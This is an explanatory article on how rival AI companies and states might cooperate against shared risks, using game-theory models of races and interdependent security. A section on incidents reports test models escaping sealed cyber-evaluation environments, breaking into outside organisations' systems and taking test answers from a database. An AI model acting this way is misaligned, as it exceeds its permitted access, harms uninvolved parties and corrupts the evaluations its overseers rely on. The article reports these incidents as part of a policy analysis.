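# Coopetition between rival states and companies that face shared AI risks

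## What coopetition means and who is competing over AI

Coopetition means that rivals cooperate on some matters while competing on others. The word comes from business, where two firms may share a factory or a technical standard and still compete for the same customers. In artificial intelligence (AI), it refers to the hope that companies and governments racing to build the most capable systems can still work together against accidents and misuse that would hurt all of them. The main rivals are a few American companies, their Chinese competitors, and the governments of the United States and China.

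### The idea in business

Brandenburger and Nalebuff, two business-school professors who apply game theory to strategy, popularized the word "coopetition" with their 1996 book *Co-opetition*. They credit it to Ray Noorda, founder of the networking software company Novell, although versions of it go back to at least 1913. By their definition, businesses cooperate to create a pie and compete to divide it up, and they do both at once. A firm can compete so hard that nothing is left to divide, as US airlines did in the price wars of the early 1990s, or it can help create value and fail to secure a share.

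Nalebuff and Brandenburger's article *Co-opetition* (1997) describes the case of *The State*, a newspaper in Columbia, South Carolina, that had lost market share to *USA Today*. It tried lower prices, more colour and more local news. Its Sunday edition needed 50 percent more printing capacity than its weekday edition, so some of its presses stood idle for most of the week. *USA Today* had no weekend edition, and *The State* took on its weekday printing. The two papers continued to compete for readers and advertisers.

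Coopetition, or cooperation between competitors, was fairly rare in 1996. *The Rules of Co-opetition* (Brandenburger and Nalebuff, 2020) describes it as common across many industries and gives Apple and Samsung, and Ford and GM, as examples. Rivals usually cooperate to save money or avoid duplicating work, and sometimes because a project is too big or too risky for one firm alone.

Coopetition is harder in AI safety than in newspaper printing. If *The State* had skipped a print run, *USA Today* would have known the next morning. The main result of cooperation between AI rivals would be that a disaster doesn't happen, so a company that quietly does less than its part may go undetected for a long time.

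### Safety as the thing to cooperate on

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied the idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They start with the usual incentives to make safe products: customers pay less for dangerous ones, courts award damages, and regulators impose rules. They expect all of these to work less well in AI. Buyers can't check a complex neural network for safety, just as they can't check the software that flies a plane, and regulators have much the same trouble. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

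Competition makes this worse when coming first is worth more than coming second. A company that trims its safety work moves faster and improves its expected place in the race. This worsens the other companies' expected places, which gives them a reason to trim as well. In the end, every company holds roughly the place it would have held anyway, and every system is riskier. This is a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if none of them trimmed safety work, yet each believes it does better by trimming.

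Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the minimum level of safety in older industries to one most people accept. When they wrote, AI companies faced little of these three constraints.

In the limited form of cooperation that Askell and colleagues propose, a company "cooperates" if it keeps its investment in responsible development (testing, security, study of a system's likely effects) at an acceptable level, and it "defects" if it lets that investment fall below that level. Companies can agree not to compete on safety and still compete on research, a mixture that Askell and colleagues call coopetition. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion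 to their paper, similarly describes cooperation as taking precautions, which developers can do while still competing.

The distinction also separates this kind of cooperation from a cartel. A price war is a collective action problem for companies too, but customers benefit from it, and competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end it. But when everyone cuts corners on safety, the public loses along with the companies.

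Askell and colleagues admit that the argument assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first. Latecomers often do well in other industries, since they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If AI works the same way, companies have less reason to rush. Askell and colleagues also mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They don't believe this, but use it as a kind of worst case.

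### The cooperate-or-defect table

Askell and colleagues use a standard table from game theory to find out when cooperation is in a company's own interest. Two companies each choose to cooperate or defect without controlling the other's choice, so each company has four possible payoffs.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | *a*: both are careful | *b*: only the rival rushes |
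| **Company defects** | *c*: only the company rushes | *d*: both rush |

Let *p* be the probability, in the company's own estimation, that the rival will cooperate. Cooperating is the better bet when its average payoff is higher:

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b \;>\; p\,c + (1-p)\,d$$

In an invented example, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each side, unreciprocated cooperation 0, exploiting a cooperator 5 and mutual defection 2. If the rival cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating yields 6*p* on average and defecting yields 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 3*p* + 2. Cooperating is therefore better only if *p* is above 2/3. A company that gives its rival a 60 percent chance of being careful should rush, even though it would much prefer that both were careful and would gain nothing by cheating a rival it fully trusted.

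Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other goes after a hare gets nothing. The game has two equilibria, which are outcomes where neither party would gain by changing only its own choice. In one, both companies cooperate, and in the other, both defect. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

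If mutual defection is instead worth only 0.5, because a race would go badly for everyone, then defecting is worth 4.5*p* + 0.5. The threshold falls to 1/3, so the company should cooperate even with a rival that will probably defect.

If mutual defection is again worth 2 and exploiting a cooperator is worth 8, defecting brings 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 6*p* + 2. That beats the 6*p* from cooperating by 2, whatever *p* is. Even complete trust in the rival doesn't make cooperation the better choice, because exploiting a rival that is sure to cooperate brings 8 rather than 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces to work at that research organisation in the 1950s. Police hold two partners in crime, and each can betray the other or stay silent. Betrayal is better for each of them whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the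 only equilibrium, even though both would be better off if both stayed silent.

### Five factors that make cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues draw five factors from the table, one for the probability and one for each payoff. The figures below are for the first game, the stag hunt with payoffs of 6, 0, 5 and 2 and a threshold of 2/3, with one thing changed at a time.

| Factor | Meaning | Change | Cooperating pays if *p* is above |
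|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that the rival will cooperate | *p* rises | 2/3, as before |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | 6 becomes 8 | 2/5 |
| Low exposure | Unreciprocated cooperation costs less | 0 becomes 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a cooperator pays less | 5 becomes 3 | 2/5 |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection pays less | 2 becomes 0.5 | 1/3 |

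OpenAI gives everyday examples of some of these. Electronics makers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, so a manufacturer that kept using lead did little harm to those that complied (low exposure). A company that departs from the USB connector standard ends up with a plug that fits almost no other devices (low advantage). The example of shared upside is a series of events where fraud and risk staff from different companies compare methods, since they all gain from better ones. OpenAI gives no such example for trust, but suggests that companies could disclose what they spend on safety, publicly commit to a high standard, and develop safety benchmarks together.

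Unlike the other factors, trust moves a company towards the threshold without changing the threshold itself. More trust may therefore be enough to produce cooperation in a stag hunt, but it achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma until someone changes the payoffs. Suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 3 on every company that skimps on safety in the prisoner's dilemma above. The payoff for exploiting a cooperator falls from 8 to 5, and the payoff for mutual defection falls from 2 to −1. Cooperating is then better whether or not the rival cooperates, so trust no longer matters. The fine acts on two factors, low advantage and shared downside, and Askell and colleagues classify regulation under the same two.

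In practice the factors affect one another. If one company's incentives to be careful improve, others have more reason to trust it, and their trust gives it a further reason to be careful. A breach has the reverse effect, reducing both trust and the incentive to be careful. Askell and colleagues therefore see some value in a degree of forgiveness, since an error or a misreading could otherwise start a spiral of distrust.

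The table is too optimistic because it leaves out several obstacles to cooperation. Real cooperation comes in degrees. A company may defect unintentionally because it did not foresee the effects of a small safety budget, and it may be hard to tell whether a company is keeping an agreement. The table also leaves out repeated interaction, which makes it too pessimistic in another respect. The companies deal with each other again and again, so each has a reason to build trust early and to fear retaliation later. With enough repetition, even a prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt.

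### Which game the AI race resembles

A common argument against slowing AI development treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, opposes this argument, which it summarizes as follows: we would like to stop, but if we don't build it then they will, and that would be worse. "They" can be another company but is most often China.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues against a race between states to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from the premise used to justify it. Racing makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage. But losing control of a system that powerful would be catastrophic. Rivals might attack to stop its completion, and whoever commanded it at home could overturn a democracy. These dangers grow with the expected advantage, so Katzke and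 Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but a state that thinks it very unlikely may still prefer a risky win to mutual restraint.

A shared danger, meaning a harm that falls on a rival as well as on whoever caused it, can turn the prisoner's dilemma in the table into a stag hunt. Suppose that if either company rushes, or both do, there is a one-in-five chance of a disaster that leaves each of them at −10. Exploiting a cooperator is then worth 4.4 on average, less than the 6 from mutual cooperation. The payoff for being exploited drops to −2 and the payoff for mutual defection to −0.4. The result is a stag hunt with a threshold of 1/2, but only if both companies believe in the danger. If one of them puts the chance of disaster at one in twenty, exploitation still looks worth 7.1 to it, and it will rush. The other company,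 if it knows this, should rush too.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result for two states that can either race or pause. The game depends on how much harm each state sees in losing control, compared with the benefit of winning safely. If that harm is low enough, both states race, and the prisoner's dilemma is one case of this. As it rises, a game of trust becomes possible, and if it is very high, each state pauses whatever the other does. A RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, combines both games in one model that also includes beliefs about how soon artificial general intelligence will arrive.

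Roussel and colleagues think that states are coming to see the cost as higher, and point to open letters, polls, safety summits and new government institutes. But most of these date from 2023 and 2024, and the US government has changed course since then. Nobody seems to have settled which game the rivals are in, and they may not all be in the same one.

### The rivals in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest publicly available models. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, also compete at the frontier, the few most capable models at any given time. In China, Moonshot AI makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The technology group Alibaba also competes. In 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

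The American and Chinese governments talk about AI differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects the American statements. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach human-level general AI. President Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States is ahead. Rendall et al. judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Alibaba's roadmap is a reason to treat that judgement as tentative, though it doesn't refute it, because a company's ambitions are not state policy.

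Each country also contains competitors, so it should not be treated as a single player. American companies compete with each other at least as directly as with Chinese ones. Roussel and colleagues concede that their two-state model ignores domestic contests, such as a US president's need to win the next election.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap looks wider in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Both figures compare only released models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones, so their real lead could be longer. That lead could also vanish quickly if a rival stole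 a model, a risk that *The Manhattan Trap* treats as serious even for a heavily guarded government project.

A lead this short makes cooperation harder. Askell and colleagues expect close frontrunners to find restraint more difficult, because the closer a rival is, the more a company can gain by rushing while that rival holds back. An American company that stopped for three months while its Chinese competitors continued at the same pace could expect their released models to catch up with its own.

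## How to tell whether a danger is shared

Rivals have a reason to cooperate against a danger only if it threatens both of them. A company or government can test this by asking how much of the loss it would bear if its rival had an accident. If it would bear most of the loss, the danger is shared, and it has a stake in how careful its rival is. If it would bear none, the danger is private.

A chatbot that gives customers bad advice is mostly a private danger. The company that sells it loses business, and its rivals have little reason to help improve the chatbot because they may pick up those customers.

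The test is meant for accidents, which nobody wants. The whole loss from a deliberate attack may also reach me, but the attacker expects to gain, so the attacker and I have no common interest in preventing it. The table applies the test to five dangers. The answers are rough judgements, and several depend on the details of the case.

| Danger | If it starts with the rival, how much reaches me? | Shared? |
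|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over a very capable system | Possibly everything if nobody can stop the system; little if the rival shuts it down in time | Yes, in the severe cases |
| AI-aided cyberattack by criminals or a runaway AI agent | Some, depending on how far we both rely on the same software and services | Partly |
| Biological misuse by third parties | Nearly all, for a disease that spreads between people | Yes |
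| Accidental military escalation | Nearly all, if I am the other state in the crisis | Yes, between those states |
| A rival's deliberate use of AI against me | All of it, while the rival expects to gain | No |

Biological misuse is the clearest case of a shared danger. If a terrorist used one company's model to design a contagious pathogen, the disease would reach a rival's staff and customers too, and it would soon spread to other countries.

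Cyberattacks are harder to classify as a shared danger or not, because the same capability can serve a criminal or a spy, or cause harm that nobody intended. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. One category covers people who use AI as a weapon, and another covers dangerous capabilities that could do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, though the paper notes that the two overlap. A government may want to keep AI hacking tools away from criminals but have them for its own intelligence service. It can still cooperate with a rival government against the criminals, but neither will expect the other to give up spying.

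Whether a danger is shared also depends on which rivals are involved. If an American company had a serious accident, the US government might restrict all American developers. Those restrictions would hurt the company's domestic rivals even if the accident itself did not, while Chinese companies could benefit.

A danger can be very large without being shared between rivals. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with them. If the harm falls mainly on outsiders, two rival companies could both cause it without losing much themselves. Self-interest would not make them careful, so they would need liability or regulation.

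### AI agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, several companies learned that an AI accident at another company had affected them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models took the test answers from its database. Nobody had told them to do this. They also got into four accounts on other services.

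Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its servers and reported it to law enforcement before it knew that the source was an OpenAI test model. In *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers*, Gold (2026) compares the escape to an engineered virus leaving a containment laboratory and turning up in a neighbouring facility.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations from test environments that Anthropic and a contractor wrongly believed were cut off from the internet. One of the three was a company that was never a target, but its systems automatically picked up something harmful that a model had put online. The first two organisations Anthropic managed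 to contact had noticed nothing.

The harm has also crossed a border. According to the broadcaster VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

This is good evidence that harm can spread beyond its source, but weaker evidence that rivals share that harm. None of the known victims competes with OpenAI or Anthropic to build frontier models, and the damage was small compared with the disasters in the table. But one victim had no connection with the test, so a company can't assume it is safe just because a rival's system has no reason to attack it.

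The accident at OpenAI also affected its rival Anthropic indirectly. Anthropic had to carry out a large search for incidents of its own, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious runs. But it probably benefited overall, because its earliest incident dated from April and it might not have looked for any of them without OpenAI's disclosure.

### Interdependent security

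Rivals that share a danger may still not protect themselves against it. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) explains why with the example of airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that does no screening. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 left Malta in a bag that changed planes in Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected the bag.

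Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AI companies are in the same position. A company hit by a disaster loses 100. A company that doesn't protect itself has a disaster with probability 0.4, and that disaster reaches the other company with probability 0.75. This second probability is one way to put a number on the test above. An unprotected rival therefore exposes a company to a 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 chance of losing 100. Protection costs 34 and removes the danger that starts within the company, but not the danger that starts with its rival. A company hit by both disasters still loses only 100, because either one is enough to ruin it.

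| Expected cost to the company | Rival protects itself | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Company protects itself** | 34 | 34 + 30 = 64 |
| **Company does not** | 40 | 40 + (0.6 × 30) = 58 |

The last cell includes the 0.6 because the rival's disaster adds to the company's losses only if the company has not already ruined itself.

If the rival protects itself, protection costs the company 34 and saves it 40, so the company should buy it. If the rival does not, protection still costs 34 but saves only 28, because there is a 30 percent chance that the company will lose everything anyway. It is therefore an equilibrium for both companies to protect themselves and also for neither to, which makes this another stag hunt. Each company's expected cost is 34 in the good equilibrium and 58 in the bad one.

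In general, let *p* be the probability that an unprotected company has a disaster, *q* the probability that it passes one on to the other, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of protection. Both outcomes are stable when

$$pL(1-q) \;<\; c \;<\; pL$$

which here means a cost between 28 and 40. If protection costs less than 28, each company buys it whatever the other does. If it costs between 40 and 58, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. For an AI company, much of the cost of protection is the ground it loses in the race, so a close race could push the cost above 40.

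Within the range where both outcomes are stable, one company can tip the other into protecting itself by doing so first. Suppose that neither protects itself and then one of them starts to. Its expected cost rises from 58 to 64, but the rival's expected cost is now 34 if it follows and 40 if it doesn't. The rival should therefore follow, which brings both companies' costs down to 34. The company that moves first accepts an extra cost of 6 in the hope of saving 24. The rival has to be able to see that the first company has protected itself, which is easier with baggage scanners than with safety research.

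A fine of slightly more than 6 on any unprotected company would produce the same result without requiring trust. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that the airlines' trade association could set a screening rule and let its members refuse bags from airlines that broke it. AI companies have no equivalent, because they can't block the harm from a rival's accident.

In this model, sharing a danger more fully gives a company a stronger reason to want its rival to be careful, but no stronger reason to be careful itself. If the rival protects itself, the company's own protection costs 34 and saves 40, however easily disasters spread. If the rival does not, protection saves less the more easily disasters spread, and only 24 when every disaster reaches the other company.

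The number of companies also matters if one failure can hit all of them at once, as when a computer virus infects a whole network. A severe loss of control would be more like that than like a suitcase bomb, which destroys one plane. In the network version of Kunreuther and Heal's model, with the same numbers as before, protection saves 28 when there is one unprotected rival, about 20 when there are two and less than 7 when there are five. As the number of unprotected computers grows, the incentive to protect one more approaches zero.

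Real rivals don't all face the same costs. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to unequal parties and gives conditions under which a change by one party sets off a cascade. In the two-company example, if protection costs one company 25 and the other 34, the first will buy it regardless and the second will then follow, so the bad equilibrium disappears. Someone trying to start cooperation could therefore begin with the company that has the lowest safety costs, or reduce those costs for one of them.

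Safeguards against misuse can also divert an attacker instead of stopping him, as in Kunreuther and Heal's example of the burglar alarm, where a burglar who sees an alarm on one house robs the house next door. A terrorist whom one company's model refuses to help may try another company's model. If he then releases a contagious disease, the company that refused him suffers anyway, unlike the household with the alarm, so the company's safeguards do little to protect it unless its rivals adopt them as well.

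### Racing towards a shared disaster

The airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's model save money by skipping security, but they don't win anything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), an early model of an AI race, adds a prize. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. With probability *s* the AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, equally bad for every team.

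A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival. Against this, it has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that event it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

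$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With *µ* = 2 and full enmity, two teams take every precaution. Three teams cut safety to 2/3, which leaves a one-in-three chance of disaster, and with five teams the chance is 60 percent. If the enmity between the five is halved, it falls to 20 percent. The disaster is completely shared in all of these cases. The teams risk it because losing to a rival is also bad for them.

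Hostility matters in a similar way in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states. If the rivals are moderately adversarial, the state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. It may use the technology while still behind if they are highly adversarial.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, *µ* = 2 and full enmity, there is no risk if the teams know neither team's capability. If each knows only its own, the probability of disaster is 1/3, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. If both know both capabilities, the probability is 5/12. The leader can then see how far ahead it is, and it has to cut its safety level to the size of its lead so that even a completely reckless follower could not overtake it. For example, a leader with a lead of 0.3 sets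 its safety level at 0.3, which gives a 70 percent chance of disaster.

This finding is awkward for anyone who hopes to build trust between AI companies through openness, but it has limits. Armstrong and colleagues also find that public information can be safer than private information when both enmity and the importance of capability are low. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing capabilities leads some states to compete less because they learn they are far apart, and others to compete harder because they learn they are close. The second effect looks more relevant now, since the leading Chinese and American models are so close. But these findings are about information on capabilities. They give no reason to hide safety methods or accidents, and OpenAI's disclosure in July helped a direct competitor find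 its own failures.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies dividing scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Speed improves a company's chance of being first, and safety lowers the risk of catastrophe. In the model, when more companies split the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

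When there are more than a certain number of companies, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that AGI is worth 50 to the company that builds it first if all goes well, that a disaster is worth −100 to every company, and that the chance of disaster is 40 percent whoever wins. Being first is worth (0.6 × 50) − (0.4 × 100) = −10. A company would rather that nobody built AGI, which is worth 0. But if a rival builds it first, the company faces the same 40 percent chance of disaster and gets no prize if all goes well, which is worth −40. If it expects its rivals to go ahead, it should try to beat them. Dziuda gives the same reason in an account by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), saying that a catastrophe would hit the companies whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

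A worse disaster would not change this choice. If it lowered every company's payoff by 1,000, being first would be worth −370 and coming second −400, and the difference would still be 30. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports this cancellation in a model of when to deploy AGI. The risk appears in every player's payoff but drops out of the comparison that determines when they deploy, so its size does not deter them.

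Cancellation is complete only if a company's own choice has no effect on the chance of disaster. Normally a company that speeds up makes a disaster somewhat more likely, and it bears part of that extra risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much restraint this produces during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability would be 4.1 percent.

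These figures describe a scenario, since Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's worked example. Gan's comparison of the causes of the race is more useful. The companies race partly because each ignores the risk it imposes on the others, and partly because each wants the prize. Gan attributes about 65 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability to the contest for the prize, averaging over the order in which the two causes are removed. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap. Making companies pay for the harm they do to each other would therefore help, but much of the problem would remain.

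Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that if one company can convincingly bind itself to move cautiously and invest more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, however, when one company adopts the coordinated pace, rivals slow only partway to it, and their response depends on how the prize is divided. A company that commits itself alone would probably reduce the danger somewhat, but much less than a rule for everyone would.

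The number of competitors also affects which policies help. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer companies than the critical number, this can also make the outcome safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few companies. A government project that puts safety before speed may help by making private competitors more cautious. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may sincerely want regulation while they race, because a common rule would remove the pressure on them to keep up.

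### Believing in the danger

Rivals restrain themselves only if they believe the danger is real, and one company's doubt can be enough to remove the good equilibrium for both, as in the earlier stag hunt. In the interdependent security example, a modest error is enough. A company that puts its own chance of disaster at 0.3 instead of 0.4 expects protection to save it at most 30, so it won't pay 34 for it.

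A company that doubts its own AI disaster would hurt it is more likely to become careful if it is persuaded that it would be hurt. Telling it that the disaster would also ruin its rival does not change its decision, unless it cares about the rival or would have to pay for the damage.

Governments agree more about some AI dangers than others. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from a Geneva security policy centre, lists four worries that recur across countries: cyberattack, biological and chemical misuse, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. According to the piece, almost no government disputes the biological danger, and loss of control is the most debated of the four. The piece promotes a report in favour of a global compact, so it may overstate the agreement, but its ordering of the dangers is plausible.

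Loss of control over AI could be the most fully shared danger, but it is also the one where people disagree most about whether it is real. Governments take cyberattacks seriously but also carry them out, so they share that danger only in part. Biological misuse by third parties is a good place for rivals to start cooperating, because the danger is widely accepted as real and almost fully shared.

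Expert opinion could narrow the differences but does not settle them. The panel assembled by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 at 21.5 percent on average, if companies and governments carry on as they are. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The estimates are personal judgements, so a government that doubts the danger can easily dismiss them.

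Persuading a government that AI is dangerous may also persuade it that AI is worth having. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called hopes for a safety treaty fanciful. He argued that a state convinced enough of AI's power to fear it will also see that economic and military dominance are at stake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma if those who favour racing were right, but argues that they overestimate what the winner would gain and overlook how far one side's racing makes the other side race. If that is right, a state needs an accurate view of both the danger and the gains from winning before it will slow down.

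## When slowing down pays each rival

A company that believes in a shared danger still has to decide how fast to develop AI, and it can change its speed at any time in response to its rivals. The cooperate-or-defect table reduces this to a one-time choice. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can adjust their speed continuously, and ask when either would slow down out of self-interest, without a government forcing it to. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

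### A race against a safety line

Each company chooses a speed between 0 (paused) and 1 (racing). A paused company keeps its current capability and can resume at any time. The frontier is the capability of the leading company.

Safety work advances at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. It sets a safety line, the highest level of capability that poses no danger at a given date. When the frontier is above the line, disaster arrives at some hazard rate, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. This rate may rise as the frontier moves further above the line. Existing systems create the hazard, so it continues during a pause until safety work catches up. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, whichever of them was ahead.

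Until then, a company with capability $A_1$ whose rival has capability $A_2$ earns profit at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_1-\beta A_2}$$

Each company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both companies earn more when they advance together. They discount future profit at rate *r*. Development costs nothing, so danger is the only reason to slow down.

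Pacing means holding development to the speed of safety work, *g*. Two companies that start on the safety line can pace together forever and run no risk. If they race, they pull away from the line at speed 1 − *g*.

### Three levels of danger

Whether companies race or pace depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs.

| Hazard rate above the safety line | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing |
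| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not universal racing |

If the hazard varies with distance from the line, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate at which a race starting from the line would have the same value.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two companies that race together with two that pace together. The racers advance faster by 1 − *g*, and joint progress raises profit at rate *α* − *β*, so racing adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to the growth of their profits. The hazard works like an addition to the discount rate, since a company may not survive to collect its profits. If the hazard is smaller than the extra growth, both companies do better by racing, even after accounting for the risk of disaster. They then have no collective action problem, although the public may have a serious problem.

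The upper cutoff applies to a company that is ahead of a rival who will race regardless. If the leader slows to the speed of safety work, it avoids danger until the rival catches up, but its own profit grows more slowly by (1 − *g*)*α*. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally either way, so *β* drops out of the comparison. Above this cutoff, the period of safety is worth more to the leader than the profit it gives up, so it slows down even though the rival won't.

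Between the cutoffs, both companies prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but neither can achieve it alone. This is another stag hunt, in which the companies can watch and respond to each other. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)*β*, so it exists only because each company's progress hurts the other.

Two company heads have described themselves as in roughly this position. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which presents an earlier model, quotes an exchange from January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These remarks fit the middle region, but a company with no intention of slowing down could make them too.

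### A worked example

Let *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh use these values in an illustration where the hazard rises with distance from the line. Unless credited to them, the figures below are new calculations from their formulas for a simpler case, where the hazard *λ* is the same everywhere above the line.

The cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. For companies that start level on the line, and measured in multiples of current profit, the two courses are worth

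$$\text{pacing}=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}=\frac{1}{2.5}=0.40 \qquad \text{racing}=\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}=\frac{1}{2+\lambda}$$

At a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 0.435, so both companies race and neither regrets it. At a hazard of 0.9, the value of racing falls to 0.345, and each company would prefer that both pace. Racing remains an equilibrium, though, because neither gains by pacing alone.

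Whether a leader slows down can depend on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and one company is on the line with a lead of 0.1. It could pace until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing without its lead, and Fudenberg and Koh value this course at 0.340. Racing from the start is worth 0.345, so a leader that expects this doesn't slow down. If the rival would instead pace once it drew level, slowing down would be worth 0.370, and the leader would do better to slow down.

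At a hazard of 1.2, racing is worth 0.313 to the leader. Staying on the line is worth at least 0.333 for as long as the lead lasts, even if the rival never slows. Racing everywhere is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

### Starting late or with a large lead

Pacing is easiest to establish between companies that are equally advanced and still at the safety line. If the frontier is already above the line, the companies have to pause, forgoing growth and living with the danger until safety work catches up. If safety work is too far behind, they prefer to keep racing.

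In the example with a hazard of 0.9, level companies give up on waiting once the frontier is more than about 0.06 above the line. Two racing companies would reach that point about 0.12 time units after leaving the line. The average time to disaster at that hazard is 1.1 time units, so they would lose the chance to return long before a disaster is likely. A rule that requires companies to slow down only when danger becomes visible could therefore take effect too late to be in their interest.

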